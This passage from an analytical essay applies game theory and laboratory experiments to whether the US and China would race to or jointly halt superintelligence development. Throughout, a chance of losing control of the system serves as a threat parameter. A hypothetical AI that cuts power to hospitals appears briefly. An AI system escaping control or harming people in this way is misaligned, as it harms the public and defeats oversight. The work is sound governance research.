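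π also remains after the cancellation. Leading is better than following only if π*V* is larger than *I*, so if π is zero, neither state deploys, whatever the prize. Tan has therefore shown that fear of how terrible the disaster would be may not stop a race already under way, but the belief that nobody could control the system still would. That belief has to be very firm, though, because most of the money is already spent by the time a system is ready. If deploying costs only 0.1, a 1% chance of control is enough to make a state indifferent between leading and following.

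In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan gives a second reason to race: states view defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse than a high risk of catastrophe. His equations don't include this, because a follower under an aligned AGI gets zero, the same as if nobody had built anything. Adding a loss of 10 for defeat raises the trust needed for a halt in the example from 25% to 43%, but the joint halt remains stable.

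### Lesser disasters

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "Chernobyl moment", won't slow the race, though some people expect one to frighten governments into cooperating. His examples include a trading system that sets off a financial collapse and a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. He argues that such events would raise the leaders' estimate of *D*, but *D* cancels out.

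Tan thinks a lesser disaster might speed up the race. If a state believes that its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's, going first is worth an extra *D* times the difference between the two chances. Suppose it puts its own chance at 50% and its rival's at 40%. The advantage of leading over following then rises from 4 to 6, or to 8 if *D* doubles. Each state can believe this about itself. Tan makes one exception, for a disaster severe enough to make governments change the payoffs through liability rules or an agreement to share the prize.

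His prediction holds for accidents that only teach leaders how much damage AI can do. An accident in which operators lost control of a system would also be evidence about π. If it lowered both governments' estimates of π from 50% to 5%, AGI would have to be worth more than 20, up from 2, for leading to be better than following. The prize in the example is only 10, so neither state would want to deploy even if its rival was about to.

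### Liability and sharing the prize

Tan's first remedy is to charge the leader but not the follower. Before deploying, a state would place money in a catastrophe bond or an escrow account, and would forfeit it if the deployed system lacked independent safety certification. In the example, it takes a bond of 8 to remove the advantage of going first, because in Tan's equation the state loses the bond only if the system turns out to be misaligned, which happens half the time. In his text, a state that deploys an uncertified system forfeits the bond whatever happens, so a bond of 4 would be enough. A bond of 2*D* would make each state wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two of them together.

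He concedes that no state could put up twice the cost of global ruin, and that a leader might think dominance worth forfeiting the money. Washington and Beijing would also need someone neither could overrule to hold the money.

The second remedy raises *S*, so that the follower gets part of the prize. Tan borrows this from the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for distributing the profits of AI. If the follower in the example receives 40%, both states expect a payoff of −8 and neither gains by going first. At 50%, a lead is worthless even if control is perfectly possible. A small share has little effect. At 10%, the value of AGI at which states start to race rises only from 2 to 2.5. The follower also has to believe that a state with overwhelming power would keep its promise to share.

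Being second to build AGI may still be worth something. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because the winner would still have to find valuable tasks for it and perform them more cheaply than by other means. It recommends that the United States prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, which only makes sense if a follower can recover.

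A state can also make it less dangerous to be behind without its rival's agreement. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast about the paper, Mueller warns against seeing the competition as a race in which crossing some threshold inevitably lets one state dominate the world. Leaders who stopped seeing it that way would have less reason to fear coming second, even if their views on alignment didn't change.

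Tan expects inspections to help at first and hurt later. While monitoring shows that the laggard is years away, the leader can take its time over safety. But once it shows that the leader is almost finished, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore wants to combine verification with prize-sharing.

### Moves in sequence and risk that accumulates

Tan's game ends with a single deployment, while Root models repeated interactions that make the rivalry worse. Repetition usually helps cooperation, because a country that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. A breakthrough that ends the contest removes that threat. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* describes a similar problem, using a model where states choose in each period to comply with a restraint agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. The closer they believe AGI is, the less time they expect to have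 for punishing cheating. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that cheats purely to get AGI first is deterred only if the other side can detect the cheating.

The possibility of a first strike makes leading less attractive than in Tan's game, where the follower accepts the result. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Players who were behind could see the leader's deployment as a threat to their existence.

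Cooperation on nonproliferation may become possible in Root's last model, where risks build up as the race goes on. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each country that races adds a 5% chance of catastrophe per year. After ten years, the total risk is 64% if both race and 40% if only one does. A country that stops alone lowers its own risk by 24 percentage points, and that reduction is worth more the larger *D* is. In Tan's game, by contrast, a state that waits while its rival deploys doesn't reduce the risk at all. As in the LessWrong model, the result changes once each additional project adds its own danger.

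### Racing up to the line

Even if two governments were certain they could never control a superintelligence, they might still race to build less capable AI. CNAS lists faster economic growth, influence over what the world reads and sees, and new military capabilities among the ways AGI could shift power between the US and China. Systems well below superintelligence could bring some of these gains, and a state could lose a war or its export markets to a rival that fully controlled its AI.

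Such gains may accumulate. One RAND model tracks how advanced rival blocs' AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they own. In some scenarios, advanced AI speeds up AI research, while in others, revenue from widespread use funds more investment. Either can make an early lead permanent, but many of the key factors are uncertain, so the simulations cover a range of assumptions.

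Abraham and colleagues show how these interim returns can support caution or undermine it. In one version of their repeated game, both countries stay cautious until either accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. With the earlier values of 10 for first place and 2 for second, and a 20% chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, a shared cost of acceleration of 1 is too low to make caution stable in a single decision. In the repeated game, ordinary AI might also give each country 2 per round if both are cautious and 1.5 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 3. Caution is then stable if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance is 50%. If joint acceleration gives each country 2.5 instead of 1.5, caution fails in both cases, and would fail however distant AGI was, because the threat of a race can't deter countries that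 both gain more by racing.

Stopping just short of superintelligence is also dangerous. Nobody knows where the line is, so a state could cross it by mistake. A state that stopped just below the line would need little time to cross it, so its rival would have little time to notice.

### Who gains more from a halt

Realist scholars of international relations, such as Kenneth Waltz and Joseph Grieco, argue that states may refuse agreements that benefit everyone. No authority above them guarantees their safety, and today's partner could use its larger gains against them later. A state therefore asks who will gain more as well as whether it will gain. Grieco expressed this as a formula:

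value of an agreement = own gain − *k* × (rival's gain − own gain)

The number *k* measures how much the state worries about falling behind. If it is zero, the state cares only about its own gain.

In the earlier table of assurance thresholds, a joint halt saves the leader 1.16 and the laggard 2.44 when the chance of loss of control is 20%. Under the formula, the leader would reject the halt if *k* were above about 0.9. At a 90% chance, the halt saves the leader 8.02 and the laggard 8.18. The leader would then reject it only if *k* exceeded 50, so even a very suspicious leader should agree.

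The gains from weaker AI remain unequal because they don't depend on anyone controlling a superintelligence. Suppose a freeze at present capabilities is worth 10 to the leader and 6 to the laggard, while a higher ceiling that lets the laggard catch up is worth 8 to each. A race is worth nothing to either. Both prefer either deal to a race, but the leader wants the freeze and the laggard wants the higher ceiling. American and Soviet negotiators had similar disputes over parity in nuclear weapons.

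The two states may also want to limit different things. Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that the United States may focus more on frontier models while China focuses on spreading AI through its economy. A cap on the most capable models would then hurt the United States more, while limits on deployment would hurt China more. Beijing might ask for access to American technology in return for accepting a freeze. CNAS, however, recommends that the United States make sure its resources and technology do not aid Chinese AI development.

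Bargaining over such terms can take a long time even when both sides want a deal. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that the longer an agreement is likely to last, the more reason each side has to hold out for better terms. In the example, a leader that settles for the higher ceiling now gets 8, while one that waits a month might get the freeze, which is worth 10. If each month of delay carries a 1% risk of losing everything, waiting is the better choice when the leader sees more than a 4% chance that the laggard will give in. If the monthly risk is above 20%, waiting is never the better choice. Two governments could agree that a superintelligence would kill everyone and still spend years haggling, as long as they thought nobody was about to build one.

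Supporters of the argument can reply that all this concerns the terms of a halt, and that both states would still want one. Under the strong version, this reply is largely right, because a breakdown in talks over the ceiling gives neither state a reason to build a superintelligence, though both may keep moving towards a threshold they can't identify. Under the weak version, bad terms can make the leader prefer racing to halting. With a 20% chance of loss of control, the leader gains only 1.16 from stopping, so it would rather race than accept a ceiling that meant a greater loss in growth and military strength. With a 90% chance, it could accept a loss almost seven times as large.

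## Uncertainty and disagreement about how hard alignment is

So far, both governments have used the same chance of loss of control, *q*, and each has known that the other does. Real governments are unlikely to agree so neatly. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so any figure for *q* is a judgement, and two governments with different advisers and different secrets may judge differently. Uncertainty about how hard alignment is can affect the argument in four ways:

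- Both governments may share an estimate that falls short of certainty.
- The two governments may hold different estimates.
- Each may be unsure what the other believes.
- A government's estimate may depend on its lead, because a lead gives it time for safety work.

### A shared estimate

Suppose again that victory has a value of 1, defeat −1 and doom −9 (*V* = *L* = 1, *D* = 9), so the crossover is at 10%. Two governments that both estimate *q* at 20% then want a joint halt, whatever the lead.

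If the governments decide only once, it doesn't matter why they put the chance of losing control at 20%. They might think that any attempt to control a superintelligence has a one in five chance of failing, or that there is a one in five chance that control is impossible and that otherwise it is easy. Either way, a lone builder's expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. The difference matters only if the governments can learn more before they decide.

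A shared estimate can also change. If both governments halt because they put *q* at 12%, one encouraging research result could lower their estimate below 10%, and each would then want to build while the other held back. A halt based on an estimate of 90% could last through many encouraging results.

### The more optimistic government decides

A joint halt is stable only if each government's estimate of *q* is above its crossover. Suppose Beijing puts *q* at 30% and Washington puts it at 5%. The average is 17.5%, well above the crossover, but each government acts on its own estimate. Washington expects 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 from building alone, so it builds even if it is certain that China will halt. If Beijing sees this coming, it builds too, despite its higher estimate of *q*, because it expects −2.7 from an even race and −3.4 from halting while Washington builds.

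A government can have the higher *q* and still be the more optimistic one in this sense. If Washington put *q* at 15% but considered doom only four times as bad as victory is good, its crossover would be 20% and it would build. Beijing might put *q* at only 12% and still halt, because its crossover was 10%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes a similar exception in a footnote for readers whose estimates put them below the crossover.

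An optimist can cause more trouble when it is in the lead. A laggard that puts *q* at 5% and has a 10% chance of winning expects −1.21 from an open race. It would gladly sign a treaty and then be tempted to cheat, so inspections might be enough to restrain it. A leader with the same estimate and a 90% chance of winning expects 0.31 from an open race, so it would sign only if the laggard offered concessions worth more than 0.31. Without reliable enforcement, the concessions would have to be worth more than 0.5 and last as long as the leader kept its word. A laggard that puts *q* at 30% expects −3.26 from a race, so it could offer large concessions and still do better than by racing.

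The result is different if superintelligence still arrives after a pause, as in the KU Leuven model. There, a leader with a 90% chance of winning will pause if the laggard does, however mild it thinks a catastrophe would be, so whether the pause holds depends on how bad the laggard thinks a catastrophe would be. This is an inference from the model's thresholds, since Roussel and colleagues assume both states agree on how bad it would be and leave differing beliefs to future work.

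Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe a related problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises when several agents all want the common good and any one of them can take an action that affects everyone. If each follows its own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is best, because only one agent needs to overrate the benefits or underrate the harm.

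Suppose the true value of *q* is 20%, and each government has a 20% chance of estimating it at below 10%. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 36% chance that at least one of the two does so. With five governments, the chance is 67%. Governments that rely on the same research will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures. But rivalry makes the problem worse than it is among altruists, because a government that sees its rival building has a reason to build too.

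*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to Bostrom and colleagues, points out that they concede the historical record does not support their remedy, a "principle of conformity" that discourages agents from acting alone. This objection has some force for ordinary inventions but less for superintelligence, because a record of only actions that humanity survived is weak evidence about one it might not survive.

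### Doubt about what the other side believes

Two governments might both put *q* at 20% without knowing that they agree. Suppose one of them gives even odds that its rival is fearful enough to halt. The payoffs are as before, and the last column averages the two possibilities:

| | Rival halts | Rival builds | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 0 | −2.6 | −1.3 |
| **Build, with a 90% chance of winning** | −1 | −1.16 | −1.08 |
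| **Build, with a 50% chance of winning** | −1 | −1.8 | −1.4 |

A state with a 90% chance of winning builds, because its expected payoff is −1.08 if it builds and −1.3 if it halts. It would halt only if it were at least 59% confident that its rival would halt too. A state with a 50% chance of winning needs only 44% confidence, so it halts. The two states act differently only because their chances of winning differ, since they are equally afraid of losing control and equally unsure of their rival.

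The leader's doubt can also change the laggard's choice. With a 10% chance of winning, the laggard needs only 14% confidence that the leader will halt, and it would have been willing to halt too. If it realizes that the leader is going to build, that confidence drops to zero and it builds as well. Although both governments wanted a joint halt, they end up racing because the leader wasn't sure what the laggard believed.

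At *q* = 50%, the leader would need only 18% confidence, so 50% confidence would be more than enough. Doubt on this scale is mainly a problem for the weak version of the argument.

A government can't easily remove such doubts by watching what its rival does. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. A government that built data centres in case talks failed might convince its rival that it never meant to halt.

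### How small doubts spread

Much smaller doubts can start a race. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) study two governments that each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each knows its own willingness to arm but not the other's. Nearly every type of government prefers mutual restraint, but a few would arm whatever the other side did.

To see how a race could start, suppose 2% of governments would always build. Another 3% would halt if they trusted their rival completely, but not if there were a 2% chance that it would build. They build too, which raises the chance to 5%. That leads a further group of governments to build, and so on. If each increase leads enough of the remaining governments to build, all of them eventually do, although each thinks there is only a 2% chance that its rival is one that would always build. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race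 can be the only equilibrium even when such determined governments are very rare. The result requires enough uncertainty about how strongly the other side prefers one outcome to another; otherwise, governments stop joining in before all of them build.

Baliga and Sjöström assume that the two governments' preferences are independent. That assumption suits differences in how much leaders dread defeat, but not differences in their beliefs about how hard alignment is, because both governments are trying to estimate the same fact. Economists study situations like this with "global games", in which each player gets a slightly inaccurate private signal of the same fact.

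Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, explain the idea with Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme's example of two investors. The same payoffs can describe two states deciding whether to halt. A state that halts gets *θ* if its rival halts too, and *θ* − 1 if its rival builds. A state that builds gets 0. If both states know that *θ* is, say, 0.4, they are in a stag hunt, where a joint halt and a joint race are each stable.

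Now suppose each sees only its own estimate of *θ*, which contains a small error:

1. A state whose estimate is below 0 builds whatever it expects its rival to do.
2. A state whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is about a 50% chance that its rival's estimate is lower than its own. In that case the rival probably builds. Halting is then worth about *θ* − 0.5, which is negative, so this state builds too.
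3. States with slightly higher estimates can now expect their rivals to build at slightly higher estimates, and the same reasoning applies to them. It continues until the estimate reaches 0.5.

Similar reasoning works downwards from high estimates, where a state would halt whatever its rival did. In the only equilibrium, each state halts if its estimate is above 0.5 and builds if it is below. Two states that both estimate 0.4 therefore race, although a joint halt would give each about 0.4 and a race gives them nothing. They race however small the errors in their estimates are. Each state might be almost sure that *θ* is above 0.2, almost sure that its rival is almost sure of this, and so on for many steps, but they would still lack common knowledge of it.

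Despite this example, a joint halt can survive some doubt. Morris and Shin report a result by Atsushi Kajii and Morris that a joint choice survives small doubts if the two players' assurance thresholds add up to 1 or less. At *q* = 20%, the thresholds add up to 0.88 in an even race (0.44 each) and 0.73 in a 90–10 race (0.59 and 0.14), so the joint halt survives in both. At *q* = 12%, the sums are 1.62 and 1.36, and the joint race survives instead. The change comes at a *q* of about 18% in an even race and 15% in a 90–10 race.

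By this test, a wide lead makes a halt slightly easier, although in the example with even odds it made the leader build. The difference is in how sure the leader is that the laggard shares its fear. A leader that is nearly certain can see that the laggard needs very little assurance, so it can count on the laggard to halt. A leader with serious doubts can't count on that, and its good chance of winning tempts it to build.

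Fear of defeat raises the level of *q* needed for a halt to survive small doubts. If both governments consider defeat as bad as doom (*L* = 9), that level is 40% in an even race and 31% in a 90–10 race. The crossover remains at 10%. Between the crossover and the higher level, both governments would honour a halt that they fully trusted, but small private doubts could undo it.

Talks can help even if neither side can enforce a promise. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium where the messages carry information because not every government claims to be peaceful. Governments that always arm and governments that strongly prefer restraint both call themselves doves, since this gives them the best chance that the rival will hold back. Governments in between want most of all to match the rival's choice. They call themselves hawks, which makes the rival more likely to arm but leaves no doubt about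 what it will do. If governments that always arm are rare enough, such talks cut the chance of an arms race from 100% to almost zero.

Talks don't help when both estimates are below the crossover, because each government knows that the other has a reason to build regardless. A government can also lie. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one. Hitler signed it without intending to respect it.

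### A lead as time for safety work

If a state can use a lead to make its system safer, *q* depends on the gap. Suppose the leading state thinks a superintelligence built today would carry a 20% risk of loss of control, and that a few extra months of safety work would reduce this to 5%. Because 5% is below the 10% crossover, the state expects 0.5 from building alone instead of −1. The lead therefore changes whether the state benefits from a joint halt, even if both governments agree about how dangerous a rushed project would be.

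But the laggard may use those months to catch up. If the laggard would still build a system with a 20% risk, a leader with a 90% chance of winning expects a payoff of 0.19 from an open race and prefers it to a joint halt. If its chance of winning falls below about 84%, it prefers the halt again. Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a two-year lead on alignment therefore works only if the remaining lead still makes victory very likely.

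How much time a state needs depends on its initial level of risk. If each month of safety work cut the remaining risk by a tenth, a state that started at 20% would need seven months to get below the crossover, while one that started at 90% would need 21. Under the strong version of the argument, extra time doesn't reduce the risk, so a lead doesn't help either.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was among the first papers to model how a lead affects safety. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That team wins safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.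 At *e* = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake it. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

*s* = Δ / *e*

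At this level, the trailing team no longer gains by cutting corners, so the leader doesn't have to lower its safety any further. With full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80% with a lead of 0.2, 20% with a lead of 0.8, and zero with a lead of 1. If enmity is only 0.5, a lead of 0.5 is enough to make the project completely safe.

In this model, close races are the most dangerous, so a leader has good reason to widen its lead. But Armstrong and colleagues assume that somebody always builds the AI, which a government considering a joint halt would reject. They also assume that enough care makes the AI safe, which someone who accepts the strong version of the argument would reject.

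*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to races between states in which luck can overcome a lead. Its decisiveness parameter measures how reliably the better-performing state wins. At a decisiveness of 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of victory, and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners increases a state's chance of winning by more.

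They also examine the case where the loser's precautions affect the overall risk. Under full enmity, when states don't know their own or each other's capabilities, safety levels fall by half if winner and loser affect the risk equally, unless the race was safe enough to begin with. Each state now gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. A dangerous second system gave states a reason not to build in the build-or-halt models, but here no state can choose not to build, and the same danger makes each one more careless.

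Under other assumptions, a larger lead can increase the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high.

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, warns publicly about the dangers of AI but has already made pausing development depend on its lead. In February 2026, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning resembles Aschenbrenner's view that only a developer with a wide lead can risk pausing. However, Anthropic is a company, not a state, and it could end a pause under this policy whenever it liked.

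### Knowing the size of the lead

Inspections under a joint halt would probably reveal how far apart the two states were. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can raise the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities set at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give a risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

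A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if that capability is low, so the winner takes risks only when both teams are weak. When the teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak. But if enmity is low and neither team is very capable, it can be safer for the teams to know each other's capabilities.

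Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, but their results are more favorable to openness. Two states that compare capabilities may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, meaning that even a small lead is expected to bring victory. In the case they plot, with high enmity, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge at a decisiveness of about 6. Openness is therefore most dangerous between closely matched states in a very decisive race.

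Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show what can happen when states hide their capabilities. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". They say he hoped the Americans would believe they were far behind and give up. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States reacted by building faster. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

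A government that learns its rival is close behind may become more reckless, but it has more reason to halt if it learns its rival is equally afraid. Inspectors who count chips provide information mostly about the rival's capabilities rather than its beliefs.

### When uncertainty favours waiting

Supporters of a halt can reply that uncertainty about alignment is a reason to wait, because a state can end a halt at any time but can't undo losing control of a superintelligence. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more.

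The earlier numbers show how large it could be. Suppose *q* is 20% because control has a one in five chance of being impossible and is otherwise easy. If both states wait, research reveals which is true. If control is impossible, neither builds superintelligence. If it is easy, they race with their original chances of winning and no risk of disaster.

| | 90% chance of winning | 50% chance of winning | 10% chance of winning |
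|---|---|---|---|
| **Race now** | −1.16 | −1.8 | −2.44 |
| **Wait, learn, then decide** | 0.64 | 0 | −0.64 |
| **Permanent joint halt** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth 1.8 more to every state than an immediate race, which is the expected loss from the disaster that waiting avoids. The leader prefers waiting to a permanent halt because it will probably win the safe race that may follow, while the laggard prefers the halt. The assurance threshold, which is the confidence a state needs that its rival will wait, therefore falls from 59% to 47% for the leader and rises from 14% to 31% for the laggard.

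A leading state that would never accept a permanent halt may still prefer to wait. If it puts *q* at 5% because it sees a one in twenty chance that control is impossible, it expects 0.76 from waiting and then racing safely, compared with 0.5 from building at once while its rival waits. In an even race, a state with the same estimate expects 0 from waiting and would build at once. Uncertainty therefore gives a state with a large lead the clearest reason to wait.

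All this assumes the rival waits too. A state that waits while its rival builds loses the option, and its expected payoff in this example is −2.6 if *q* is 20%. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, models when states deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. In its model, if the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Waiting is then less risky for a leader that stays ahead.

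The halt must also allow alignment research to progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument that this progress depends on progress in frontier AI, because findings about weak systems may not apply to stronger ones and highly capable systems could do alignment research themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024. If the argument is right, stopping the most advanced projects also slows the research that would make it safe to resume. At *q* = 20%, a joint halt would still be better than a race for both states even if they learned nothing, but the leader with an estimate of 5% would again prefer to build.

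The two governments would also have to agree on when they had learned enough about safety to end a pause. Roussel and colleagues expect a state to pause only until it would benefit more from getting ahead of its rival than from further safety work. Governments that interpreted the same research differently would reach that point at different times, and once the more optimistic one resumed development, the other would too.

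## Experiments in which groups face a shared disaster

The models show what governments would do if they calculated carefully. Researchers have also run similar games with real people, usually students, who play for cash and can avoid a shared loss only if enough of them make sacrifices. They designed most of these experiments with climate change in mind, so players pay to prevent a disaster and nobody can win a prize by causing one. The results therefore show how people respond to a shared danger, but not to a chance of dominating a rival.

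### How likely the disaster has to be

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the standard design. Students played in groups of six, and each received €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they hadn't contributed. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

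| Risk of loss | Each keeps if all give €2 a round | Each expects if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of disaster was 10%, the students were right not to pay, because saving the group cost each of them more than it was worth. At 50%, paying and not paying had the same expected value. Everyone had a clear interest in reaching the target only when the risk was 90%, and half the groups still missed it, mostly by a small amount.

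That failure rate is a problem for the argument that shared fear is enough. The students all read the same instructions, so they knew the risk and knew that the others knew it. Two governments are unlikely ever to have such complete common knowledge about superintelligence.

The game also differs from a halt in a way that makes failure more likely in the game. Only the total in the account matters, so a student can hold back and hope that someone else will pay more. A state cannot hope for the same, because no amount of American restraint would make up for a superintelligence built in China, or the reverse.

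### When nobody knows where the threshold is

In the Milinski game, everyone knows that €120 is enough. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested what happens when players don't know how much is enough. In the experiment, 500 students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of five treatments. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten more that cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the student who gave it. If the group contributed too few chips, each member lost €15.

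In one treatment, the threshold was 150 chips. In the others, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150 after the students had chosen. Before choosing, each student announced a non-binding pledge.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Students who gave what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
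| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row had at least a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. In the three lower rows, disaster was almost inevitable.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break between the second and third rows. Within the range, each extra chip lowers the probability of disaster by one divided by the width of the range. If the range is ten chips wide, a chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by a tenth, which is worth €1.50 to the student who buys it. An expensive chip costs that student €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so it is worth buying. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, and the student does better to keep the money. The break comes at

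width of range = loss ÷ net cost of a chip = 15 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips

Below that width the game is a stag hunt with ten players, and above it the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

In an earlier paper, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the same two researchers found that cooperation held up when students knew the threshold but not how much they would lose by crossing it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups in experiments still cooperate more when they face an unknown threshold than when they face only gradual damage.

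Uncertainty about how hard alignment is can resemble either case. If both governments agree on what counts as a superintelligence and have to decide only whether to build one, not knowing whether they could control it resembles not knowing the size of the loss, because a builder faces a single gamble with an uncertain outcome. The experiments suggest that cooperation can survive this kind of uncertainty.

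But alignment difficulty also determines how capable a system can become before its makers lose control of it. If governments keep improving weaker AI, they are approaching that threshold without knowing where it is. Each small advance brings a definite benefit and adds only a little risk, so each government is tempted to go slightly further, just as each student was tempted to keep one more euro. This second case seems closer to what the two governments face, because neither proposes to stop all work on AI.

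A treaty could set a limit well below the lowest plausible threshold. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment could have been similarly cautious by aiming for the top of the threshold range, but each had a reason to give a little less than a full share. The formula doesn't include the number of players, so this temptation would remain with only two states.

In the model, a loss of €95 instead of €15 would have made full cooperation stable even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, but the students never faced a loss that large. By the same reasoning, if leaders consider loss of control vastly worse than forgoing some growth, cooperation between them could be stable despite great uncertainty.

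The experiment also differs from AI development in that every student's chips counted towards the same total, whereas the danger from AI may depend on whichever project is furthest ahead. A project that is behind could then pass several of its own milestones without adding any risk, while any advance by the leader could be the one that causes disaster.

### Rich and poor players

Nobody has run a laboratory test of whether a national lead in AI stops mattering when both sides fear disaster. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports the closest experiment, in which 240 students played Milinski's game in groups of six with a 50% risk of loss. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In half of the groups, it took €2 a round from every student. In the other half, it took €4 a round from three students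 and nothing from the other three. In these unequal groups, the "rich" students started the fourth round with €40 and the "poor" ones with €28. Every group, equal or unequal, had €36 in its account.

Half of the groups of each kind could also make non-binding pledges, once before the fourth round and again after the seventh. Ten groups played in each treatment, and these are the numbers that reached the target:

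| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal wealth** | 5 | 7 |
| **Unequal wealth** | 2 | 6 |

Inequality seems to have made failure more likely, although all six players faced the same disaster. However, each treatment had only ten groups. If inequality had no effect, a drop at least as large as the one from five successful groups to two would still happen about 17% of the time. The evidence that pledges helped unequal groups is somewhat stronger. If pledges had no effect, a rise at least as large as the one from two successful groups to six would happen 8.5% of the time.

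The payoffs show why inequality could matter. If everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, a rich student would end up with €26, compared with an expected €20 if everyone stopped giving. A poor student would get €14 either way, and so would gain nothing from equal giving. If the rich gave about €3 a round and the poor about €1, everyone would finish with roughly €20. The poor would then be €6 better off than if everyone stopped giving, but the rich would only break even. Any split between these two would leave both rich and poor better off than if everyone stopped giving.

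The groups that succeeded ended up close to the second arrangement. Over the whole game, including the first three rounds, their rich and poor members contributed about the same, roughly €20 each. In the unequal groups that failed, the poor gave €18.17 on average and the rich gave €12.83. The difference appeared in the fourth round, when students could first choose how much to give. Rich students gave €3.17 in the groups that later succeeded and €2.06 in those that failed. Generosity from the rich may have led the others to contribute, or some groups may have had more cooperative members.

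The students' ideas of fairness also depended on their wealth. Among the poor students, 90% agreed that the rich should contribute more from the fourth round on, compared with 62% of the rich students. American and Chinese negotiators could sincerely disagree in the same way about who should give up more under a cap on AI.

In this experiment, the gap affected the terms on which both sides would cooperate, and disagreement over those terms was enough to let the disaster happen. But the rich students' extra money gave them no better chance of defeating the poor. They also had more to lose than the poor, whereas both states would lose everything if a superintelligence escaped.

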